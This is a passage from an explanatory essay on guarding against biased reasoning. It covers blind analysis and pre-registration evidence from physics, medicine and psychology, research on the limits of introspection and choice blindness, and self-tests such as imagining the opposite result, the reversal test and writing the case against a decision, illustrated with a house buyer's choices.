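1. A computer picks a random number, say −3.7, and adds it to every result the team sees. The real data give 9.4, so the team sees 5.7.
2. The team looks for mistakes and finds a detector that may be faulty. Leaving it out changes the figure from 5.7 to 5.3.
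3. The team decides whether to leave the detector out by testing the detector. It can't be influenced by the fact that leaving it out brings the real answer from 9.4 to 9.0, because nobody knows that it does.
4. Everyone agrees that the analysis is finished.
5. The computer reveals the secret number, and the team publishes the corrected result, whatever it is.

At Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, a team measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon using a clock whose exact frequency it didn't know. Two people outside the team had set the clock and kept the number in sealed envelopes until 2021, when the analysis was complete. Physicists looking for a new particle can also hide the part of the data where it would show up and choose their methods using the rest.

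Hiding labels takes more care when the question is whether two groups differ. If someone renames the drug and placebo groups A and B, the analyst can't favour the drug, but she can still see whether the groups differ and keep trying methods until they do. To prevent this, a colleague can randomly shuffle the labels among the patients while the analyst develops her method, so that any difference she sees is due to chance.

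Blinding has an advantage over pre-registration when the data contain surprises. In *Avoidance of causality outside experiments*, Höfler and Giesche (2024) asked psychologists how motivated they were to study causes without running experiments. They had registered a plan to include only people who agreed, among other things, that nobody could do an experiment on the effects of drinking water for years. Only 8 of the 106 participants with complete data met the conditions, so the planned test was impossible. Höfler and Giesche reported this, loosened the rule, and offered their findings as five new hypotheses for others to test. If someone had hidden the motivation scores from them, they could have noticed the problem and chosen a workable rule without knowing which rule suited their hypothesis.

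Few researchers outside physics seem to use blind analysis. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies linking the brain to psychological traits, found 26 that mentioned a pre-registration and none that reported analysing the data blind.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine provides striking evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

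Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. Journals' preference for positive results probably didn't matter much, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Because the registered trials were also the later ones, Kaplan and Irvin say they can't conclude that registration caused the drop.

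Another reason for caution is that 12 of the 25 later trials on their list had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Researchers registered those trials when they were already under way. Registering that late could stop researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than a plan written before the trial started.

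The best evidence that registration made a difference comes from the later trials themselves. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported nearly half of the trials as successes. Registration prevented that choice, though this doesn't prove that they would have made it, or that researchers before 2000 did.

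### Comparing registered and unregistered studies

Several groups have compared how often registered and unregistered studies support their hypotheses. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, using the first hypothesis in each. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) included other pre-registered studies as well as registered reports.

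van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports. They matched each of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited similar literature. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024. Wiseman and Watt compared 100 hypotheses from the Edinburgh registry with 204 from unregistered studies in the journals where the registered ones had appeared.

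| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (at least one significant result) | 81% | 97% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 46% | 57% |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% |

Most of the comparisons favour registration, but the gap ranges from nothing to 52 percentage points. Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted as positive. Scheel and colleagues included partial support, which helps explain the 96%. Their comparison also includes the effect of accepting papers before the results exist.

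Van den Akker and colleagues' study may have missed a difference between registered and unregistered studies because it counted their results differently. They looked up the result for each registered hypothesis in registered studies, but counted nearly every result in the results section of unregistered ones. That count probably included minor results that the researchers had never expected to be positive, which lowered the share of positive results in unregistered studies. Registered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and were more than twice as likely to justify the sample size with a calculation. Studies with larger samples detect more real effects, which might have offset a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

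Bennett and colleagues call the difference in sports science too small to matter in practice, but their figures for unsupported hypotheses look less trivial. Among studies with a hypothesis, 28% of registered ones reported that the results didn't support it, compared with 15% of unregistered ones. Most of the remaining studies reported partial support.

If psychic abilities don't exist and every test is sound, about 5% of hypotheses about them should get support by chance. Most of psychology has no such benchmark, because nobody knows how many of its hypotheses are true. The registered studies came much closer to 5% than the unregistered ones, but their 16% is still about three times too high. Wiseman and Watt suggest that flaws in the experiments may remain, and that some negative results may be missing, because 13 of the registry's 53 hypothesis-testing studies had been discontinued or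 had not returned results.

### Who registers, and what they register

None of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to be registered. Researchers who register may be more careful or more junior, and they may choose different hypotheses to register. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies whose results somebody doubts, and these replications should fail more often whether or not they are registered.

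This kind of selection could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose researchers find support for 90% of safe hypotheses and 30% of doubtful ones, whether or not they register the study. Then 84% of unregistered studies will be positive if 90% of them test safe hypotheses, but only 45% of registered studies will be positive if 25% of them do. The 39-point gap would come entirely from which studies researchers chose to register.

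Selection could also work the other way. If researchers mainly register the studies they are most confident about, the registered hypotheses will succeed more often, and any benefit of registering will look smaller than it is.

A good way to separate the two would be to choose at random which researchers must register their studies. Such experiments are rare in this field. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review of attempts to make research more reliable, found only 5 randomised experiments among 105 studies, which covered many measures besides registration. Until there are more, comparisons within a study are useful because they hold the researchers and the topic fixed, as in the heart trials with a negative main outcome and a positive secondary one.

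In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that appeared to provide stronger evidence that practices such as pre-registration and large samples make findings more replicable. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects, confirmed them in large samples and then repeated one another's studies. About 86% of the repeats succeeded, and the researchers credited these practices. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The researchers had said that they pre-registered the measures and analyses behind its main claim, but they hadn't. The journal was also concerned that they had chosen some of these after seeing the data. Protzko and colleagues accepted the retraction because of the incorrect statements about pre-registration, but disputed the other criticisms. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories that didn't use these practices, so even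 a flawless analysis couldn't have shown that the practices caused the high success rate.

### When the paper doesn't match the plan

Registration limits researchers' choices only if they follow the plan or admit to departing from it, and readers can check this only by reading the plan. Bennett and colleagues checked the plans for the 134 registered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 cases (69%), the plan contained either no hypothesis or a different one. Wiseman and Watt cite research finding that the registered and published main outcomes differ in about a third of registered clinical trials.

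These figures may help explain why registering sometimes seems to make little difference. A plan without a hypothesis can't prevent HARKing. But not all the mismatches indicate bias. A researcher may have a good reason to change a plan, and readers can judge the reason if she gives it. Bennett and colleagues planned to compare four tiers of journals, but found so few papers in the lowest tier that they merged it with the third. They reported the change and published the original analysis as well.

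Wiseman and Watt suspect that registries work only when someone examines the plans and makes it impossible to hide them afterwards. The evidence fits this, since the gap was large for the Edinburgh registry and for registered reports, and absent in van den Akker and colleagues' sample of ordinary registrations. But the studies differ in so many other ways that nobody can yet say how much the scrutiny contributes.

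### An unplanned finding, tested twice

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense the future. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the position only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.1% of 1,560 attempts.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues repeated the experiment online in three studies with 26,483 people (*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, 2025). They registered the prediction that participants would guess the position of erotic pictures correctly more than half the time. In the main test of the first study, participants were right in 49.48% of 37,836 attempts, so the prediction failed.

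The researchers then noticed that 49.48% was rather far below half. They ran an unplanned test for a difference from 50% in either direction and got a p-value of 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4.2% of the time. Their registered plan had ruled out unplanned analyses, but the data were public and they expected other people to run such analyses anyway. They decided to report a finding from an unplanned analysis only if they also tested it in a new registered study.

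There were good reasons to doubt the finding. The unplanned analysis covered six conditions, and six independent tests of nonexistent effects have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The finding would also have been easy to fit to a theory of precognition. Gelman and Loken had pointed out in 2013 that if Bem's participants had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, one could have said that arousal interfered with their powers. One could also have said that people sense an erotic picture coming and avoid it.

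For the second study, the researchers registered the new hypothesis, which came from an unplanned finding, and planned 127,000 attempts. Participants were right 49.65% of the time, which supported the hypothesis (p = 0.013). The researchers then planned a third study with 217,800 attempts. Participants were right 50.07% of the time, consistent with guessing.

Likelihood ratios show how much each registered test should count. Before the second study, the researchers expected a success rate of 49.48% if the effect was real, and the result was about 11 times more probable at that rate than at 50%. Before the third, they expected 49.61%, but the result was several thousand times more probable at 50%. The third study is therefore much stronger evidence against the expected effect than the second is for it. Across the two studies, participants were right 49.92% of the time, and chance would produce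 a difference from 50% at least that large about a third of the time.

Registration showed which analyses were tests, but it couldn't guarantee that a test gave the right answer. If the researchers had stopped after the second study, they could have published a registered confirmation of an effect that probably doesn't exist.

Walleczek and colleagues also point out that registration can't reveal a fault in the equipment or procedure. If the software had favoured one side of the screen, the results of a registered analysis would have reflected that bias. They therefore ran the same experiments with a random number generator making the guesses instead of people, and found no significant difference from 50%. They consider a false positive the more plausible explanation for the second study's result, but say they haven't identified its cause.

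### Weak theories and biased questions

In 2020 the psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the prediction being tested. If the two are only loosely linked, a significant result is weak evidence for the theory, even if the researchers fixed every detail in advance. Szollosi's group also saw little reason to think that pre-registering would lead anyone to a better theory.

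In the precognition studies, no theory implied that people would be right slightly less than half the time. The hypothesis came from a small deviation in one set of data, and registering it didn't make it less arbitrary. If the third study had succeeded too, it would have shown that something was lowering the success rate, but not that people were sensing the future.

One reply is that registration makes a loose theory easier to recognise. A theory that could explain a success rate above or below 50% seems strong as long as its supporters can see the result before explaining it. If they have to predict a direction beforehand, they either risk being wrong or admit that the theory doesn't predict one. Registration also helps with questions that need little theory. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks needs an honest count of heart attacks, even if nobody understands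 how the drug works.

This reply seems right about what registration can do, but the objection still applies as a warning about what a registered success means. The success is good evidence for the specific prediction, but how much it supports the theory depends on how probable the prediction would have been if the theory were false.

Gelman and Loken raise a more practical difficulty, that they could never have formed their most important hypotheses in advance. They often study elections and public opinion using data that they and others already know well, so they could hardly write a plan before seeing the data. For such work they recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of picking one.

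"The Garden of Forking Paths" recommends exploring first and then running a registered replication where new data are easy to get. Its example is a study of political attitudes and perception by Brian Nosek and colleagues. Their first experiment found a large, significant effect. The replication had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

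Registration and blinding don't address bias in the choice of question. A company can test its drug only in the patients most likely to benefit, or compare it with too low a dose of a rival drug, and still register every detail. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that companies may design trials to show that a treatment works, while the government institute they studied pays for trials when the answer is uncertain.

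The house buyer could do the same with her damp wall by writing down that she will ask one particular builder and buy the house only if he calls the wall sound. This would fix her method, her stopping rule and the result that would change her mind. But suppose she picks a builder who calls 90% of sound walls sound and also calls 80% of rotten walls sound. If she starts out 50% confident that the wall is sound, his approval should raise her confidence to only 53%, however strictly she keeps to her plan.

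## What people can and cannot observe about their own reasoning

If someone asked the house buyer why she picked that builder, she might say that he has good reviews and could come on Thursday. She might sincerely believe these were her reasons even if she picked him because a friend had called him relaxed about damp. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people in her position can find their real reasons by introspection, or looking into their own minds.

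### Mistaken accounts of what mattered

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

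Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their judgements, but guess using common sense about what usually causes such judgements. For example, someone explaining why they liked a stocking might mention its knit rather than its place on a table, because only the knit sounds like a reason for liking it.

If that is right, an outsider should be able to guess as well as the person who made the judgement. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to judge a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts, including whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced their judgements. For the applicant's intelligence, their answers correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Observers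 who never saw the file, and only guessed how such facts would affect someone, were about as accurate as the women on both judgements.

People sometimes get the direction of their reasoning backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version were more likely to find his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were the same in both. They said these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they saw the traits.

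People can also misremember their original opinions. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students discussed in groups whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued against everyone else. Most students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. The house buyer would need the same kind of memory to tell whether she started at even odds on the gutter.

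### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answer, and some said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the intended answers would have done so anyway, so their explanations could have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that the word pair may have been only one of several causes, and that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

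A person who denies that something influenced her is wrong only if it did, and some of the influences in Nisbett and Wilson's paper now look doubtful. They describe insomniacs who fell asleep 28% faster after taking a dummy pill that supposedly caused alertness. In theory, the insomniacs worried less because they blamed the pill for their restlessness, but they insisted that they had forgotten about it. When the psychologists Kellogg and Baron repeated the experiment in 1975, they found the opposite effect.

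The paper also relies on dissonance experiments. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a large replication of a similar experiment, in which having a choice made no clear difference. A participant who said that having a choice hadn't affected her may therefore have been right.

Other critics question the inference. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that the stocking study tested whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't help the house buyer much, because she wants to know the cause.

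The most serious challenge to the view that people have little insight into their own choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature had actually influenced them. The average correlation between the reports and these estimates was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. Experts on decision-making had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

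Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for working out the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, who weren't paid for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that both groups would do equally well. The people choosing may have drawn on private knowledge of their own tastes instead of observing their decisions, but Morris and colleagues found little sign of this.

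Participants were less accurate at describing their overall method, such as whether they had relied on a single feature. Between 35% and 47% got this fully right, compared with 17% expected by chance. Accuracy varied widely between people, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

The house buyer could therefore probably say that she cares more about the garden than the kitchen. But the people in this experiment had no reason to hide anything from themselves, and they saw all nine features in a table, whereas the buyer's wish for the house isn't listed in the survey.

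### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these switches at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported noticing only afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two women looked very different.

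Most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. Some must have been invented, because they praised a feature that only the rejected woman had. Others clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

This effect, called *choice blindness*, has turned up in many settings, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. How often people notice the switch varies widely. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had people rate faces out of 10 and then showed them ratings that were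 three points off. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* covers decisions about who someone is, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* compares age groups.

| Study | What the researchers switched | Noticed at the time | Noticed in total, or when asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Photographs of faces | 13% | At most 26% |
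| Hall et al. | Jam and tea | – | At most a third |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | – | About 59% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | Identification decisions | 19% | 61% |
| *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* | Adolescents' choices | About 10% | About 56% |

Critics focus mainly on the gap between the last two columns. Researchers don't invite people to report anything odd, so someone may notice the switch and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a December 2025 study that measured participants' pupils and recorded what they said, found that many detected the switch.

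People who miss a switched rating may still remember their original opinion. Sagana and colleagues later told participants that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals. Participants gave the false rating on only 3% of these trials.

Choice blindness shows that people can give fluent, confident reasons for a choice they never made, so the buyer can't treat an explanation's fluency as evidence that it's true. It doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons.

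### The bias blind spot

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several biases to people and asked them how prone they were, and how prone the average American was. People rated themselves as less prone, a tendency called the *bias blind spot*. Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 in three pre-registered experiments with 969 people, and again found a large difference.

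According to Pronin, people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. When they find good intentions and no sign of bias, they conclude that they weren't biased. But a bias that works automatically "does not leave conscious traces" (Pronin, quoted in Yim's *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*). Yim points out that someone who finds no bias in herself decides that the person who disagrees with her must be biased, even though that person has also looked inward and found none.

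Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots as large as other people's, and if anything slightly larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

About half of people are less biased than average, so a person who says she is may be right. The blind spot is a finding about groups, and clever people may have better grounds than most for the claim because they avoid some biases more often. But when Irene Scopelliti and colleagues asked 661 people in 2015, only one said they were more biased than the average person. If nearly everyone who looks inward reaches the same answer, they can't use it to find out which half they are in.

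### Reasons that follow the judgement

Some psychologists think reasons normally come after the judgement they support. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt proposed that moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons, mainly to persuade others. (*Against the Bottom Line* describes something similar from the reasoner's point of view.) In an earlier study, Haidt and colleagues told people a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people called this wrong and gave reasons such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds.

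Edward Royzman and colleagues questioned this interpretation in 2015. Many of their participants didn't believe that the siblings would be unharmed, so their reasons for objecting still applied. People may have seemed to have no reasons because the interviewer had disallowed the ones they had.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that one-sided reasoning can work well. In their theory, people evolved to reason so that they could persuade others and judge others' arguments. A person arguing for one side can be lazy and partial, because the listener will look for the flaws. One piece of evidence is a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, in which 9% of people working alone solved a card puzzle, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it.

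Mercier and Emmanuel Trouche tested the theory in 2016 with two of the choice-blindness researchers. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their argument rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when it was wrong, so they could find flaws they had missed when they thought of the argument as theirs.

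This arrangement depends on a listener who disagrees. If the buyer's sister also loves the house, neither of them has much reason to look for flaws. The buyer may also grow more confident just from preparing her case, as people do when researchers assign them a side to argue.

Cushman argues that rationalization can be useful even when people explain their behaviour only to themselves. For example, a woman notices that she always crosses the road when she sees a certain dog, and decides that she must think it dangerous. If her instinct was picking up real signs of danger, she now has a belief she can use, perhaps to warn her children. But if she crossed because the other pavement was in the sun, her belief about the dog has no basis. In a published reply, Schwitzgebel and Ellis objected that Cushman's account leaves out the more typical cases, in which people defend a belief or a plan, and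 makes rationalization look less harmful than it is.

In "Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought", Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that philosophers rationalize too, because they are good at finding arguments and work on questions where a wrong answer seldom has visible consequences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had earlier given professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's, and it also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. A philosopher who cites such a principle as the reason for her verdict may have adopted it because it fitted the verdict.

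### People who approve of partial belief

Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that many people wouldn't object to their own bias even if they could see it. When asked what should guide beliefs about facts, many approved of moral, social or emotional goals as well as accuracy. Those who approved of social and emotional goals showed a self-serving bias when they received feedback about themselves, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one.

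Jettinghoff also describes a 2021 study by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo. Participants saw strong evidence that a man had possessed cocaine, and agreed that a detached observer should believe he had. They still thought his friend, who knew the same evidence, should believe him innocent out of loyalty.

A friend who knowingly follows this advice could accurately describe the direction of her reasoning if asked. But her belief is still no evidence that he is innocent, and her opinion would be a poor guide to whether to lend him money.

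People can approve of bias in general without noticing each time they are biased, and disapproving of it doesn't always prevent it. In Jettinghoff's last two experiments, even people who thought only evidence should guide beliefs were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it served a moral cause.

### Relief and reluctance

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is paying attention to and what she is sensing, and that she knows more than any observer about her emotions, opinions and plans. The buyer can notice that she felt relieved when the surveyor mentioned the gutter. She can also notice that she doesn't want to ring another builder, or that she has read the page about the garden three times and the page about the roof once.

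She can tell from her relief which answer she wanted, but not whether wanting it influenced her reasoning. Her reluctance to ring another builder is more informative because it could affect what evidence she gets. But she might be reluctant because builders charge for visits.

People can learn very little about their reasoning from feeling unbiased. Suppose that 95% of people who reasoned from the evidence feel unbiased, as do 90% of people who reasoned toward a conclusion they wanted. If someone starts out 50% confident that she reasoned from the evidence, feeling unbiased should raise her confidence to about 51%.

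She also can't observe what she would have done if the roofer had quoted £40,000. He didn't, so she has no decision to look back on. She can only predict what she would have done, and her sister, who has watched her buy things for thirty years, might predict it better.

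## Self-tests for the direction of one's reasoning

The house buyer can't tell by introspection what she would have done about a £40,000 quote, but she can test her reasoning by imagining the evidence coming out differently, recording what she thinks before it arrives, or arranging to judge it without knowing which answer is the one she hopes for. Researchers have tried only some of these tests, with mixed results.

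### Imagining the opposite result

Suppose the roofer quoted £12,000 after looking at the roof from the pavement for ten minutes, and the buyer accepted the figure. To test herself, she imagines that he had quoted £40,000 after the same inspection. If she would then have asked him to climb up and check, she is asking "Can I believe this?" about the low quote but "Must I believe this?" about the high one, and she trusts a look from the pavement only when the quote is low.

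Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried this kind of test in two experiments, one in which people evaluated new evidence on a social issue and one in which they tested a hypothesis about someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, which in the first experiment meant asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the reverse. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, the instruction to consider the opposite corrected people's judgements more than the instruction to be fair. Telling people to be fair probably adds little because most think they already are, whereas asking about the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

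A later registered report, *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), compared three remedies for confirmation bias: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and appealing to social norms. None significantly reduced people's tendency to judge evidence by whether they agreed with it. Appealing to social norms did make people less inclined to read only what they agreed with, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite had this effect.

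Even when the technique seems to work, it may not be correcting a bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who think of an opposing possibility may split the difference, or feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. If the buyer is 90% sure that the wall is sound, dropping to 70% makes her more accurate if the evidence supports 60%, but less accurate if it supports 90%. An experiment in which everyone starts out too confident can't distinguish correcting a bias from moving toward the middle.

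Imagining the opposite result is a fair test only if the same evidence would support both results equally well. The surveyor saw no sign of the structure moving, but suppose a wardrobe hid part of the wall. That wouldn't cast doubt on a crack he had seen, but it means there could be one he missed. The buyer could therefore honestly find the same inspection more convincing if the surveyor had reported a crack.

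### When a strong prior fails the test honestly

One objection to the test is that people with good reasons for their beliefs should be more suspicious of surprising results. An analyst with good reason to be nearly sure that a vaccine is harmless, for example, should check a finding of harm more closely than a finding of safety. Suppose a roof repair costs either £12,000 or £40,000, and the buyer is 95% sure of the lower figure because three neighbours with the same kind of roof each paid about that much. She would be right to check the quote only if it was the higher one, so she would fail a test that requires equal scrutiny of both answers, even though her wish for a lower price played no part.

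She can avoid this problem by asking how much the opposite result would have changed her confidence. If a roofer judging from the pavement picks the right figure 80% of the time, his quote has a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction. His £12,000 quote should raise her confidence in the lower cost from 95% to 99%, and a £40,000 quote should have lowered it to 83%. If she imagines the higher quote and still feels 95% sure, she is giving it no weight, which her neighbours' bills don't justify.

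She should also check her prior, since what she wanted may have influenced it. Would three bills for £40,000 have made her 95% sure of the higher cost? If she would have found reasons those roofs were different from hers, her 95% didn't come from the bills alone.

### Changing the person or the side

The writer Julia Galef recommends several thought experiments in her book *The Scout Mindset*. In the *double-standard test*, you ask whether you are judging other people by a standard you wouldn't apply to yourself. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) gives the example of a Democrat who wrote in 2009 about his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, a way of blocking votes in the US Senate. He imagined how he would have reacted if the Republican president George W. Bush had used a similar tactic, and realised he wouldn't have liked it.

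The buyer could imagine that her sister had fallen for the house and asked her for advice. If she would tell her sister to get a second opinion on the damp, she needs a reason for not getting one herself.

In the *selective-sceptic test*, you ask how credible you would find the evidence if it supported the other side. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* considers this a variation on the double-standard test. That seems right, since it changes the conclusion instead of the person.

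The buyer may be able to do this test using her actual reactions. Suppose one neighbour told her that the street was quiet, and she believed him. Another told her that the cellars flood, and she dismissed it as one person's story. Comparing these two reactions gives her firmer evidence than guessing how she would have reacted.

Galef also suggests an *outsider test*, which Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes as asking what a newcomer in your position would decide. This helps counter the influence of past decisions. If the buyer has spent £1,500 on the survey and legal fees, she may want to believe that the money wasn't wasted. A stranger who took over the purchase today would have the same survey without that wish.

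Some evidence suggests that an outsider's view helps with a related problem, the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. According to *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people are better at avoiding it when they estimate how long someone else will need. So the buyer might get a more realistic completion date for the roof repairs by asking when another owner's roofer would finish.

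All these comparisons can mislead if the cases really differ. Her sister may have no savings, the second neighbour may be known for exaggerating, and the stranger hasn't seen water pouring over the gutter. A bigger problem is that the buyer has to supply the answers herself. If she decides that she would have accepted a £40,000 quote calmly, she won't receive a real one to test that.

### The reversal test

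*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate it with a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable but more expensive service than others. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60% wanted to keep their combination of price and reliability, as did 58% of those with the less reliable service. Only 6% of each group preferred the other group's service.

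The two philosophers propose that anyone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. Someone who says yes to both needs to explain why the present amount is better than anything close to it. Most quantities can take many values, and only a few are *local optima*, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

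Suppose the buyer offered £300,000 for the house before the survey. Her sister suggests offering less now, but the buyer says that would be a mistake, and she thinks offering more would be too. She is therefore treating £300,000 as the best offer, even though she chose it before she knew about the roof.

She may have a good explanation. The asking price may already have allowed for the roof, or reopening the negotiation might cost more in delays than she would save. A rival bidder might also get the house if she lowers her offer. Bostrom and Ord accept such explanations, and see a sign of bias only if the person can't provide one.

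They developed the test to argue about whether raising human intelligence by safe medical means would be good. To deal with the objection that any such change would be disruptive, they add a *double reversal test*. Imagine that a poison in the water is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and that a safe gene therapy would exactly make up for it. It seems we should use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were originally. If keeping intelligence at its old level were best, we should now add more poison, which seems absurd. Someone who still objects to raising intelligence in ordinary circumstances needs a reason beyond the value of the old level.

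The reversal test works for quantities that can go up or down, such as the size of an offer, but not for the choice between buying a house and walking away. Bostrom and Ord say it is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. The test is also designed to detect attachment to how things are, but the buyer most wants a change.

### Writing the case against the house

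The buyer could also write the best argument for walking away, which would help if she has only looked for reasons to buy. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a version for people who have just learned that a study they read was invented. They hear that the opposite of its conclusion might be true, see one argument for the opposite, and write at least three of their own. The buyer's sister could supply the first argument, and the buyer could write the rest.

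Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that this kind of exercise reduces *anchoring*, in which a number people have seen pulls their estimates toward it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. A buyer who has seen an asking price of £310,000 could list reasons why it might be wrong before deciding what the house is worth.

The benefit isn't consistent, though. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment in which people judged a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings but not others. It reduced their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, a barely statistically significant difference.

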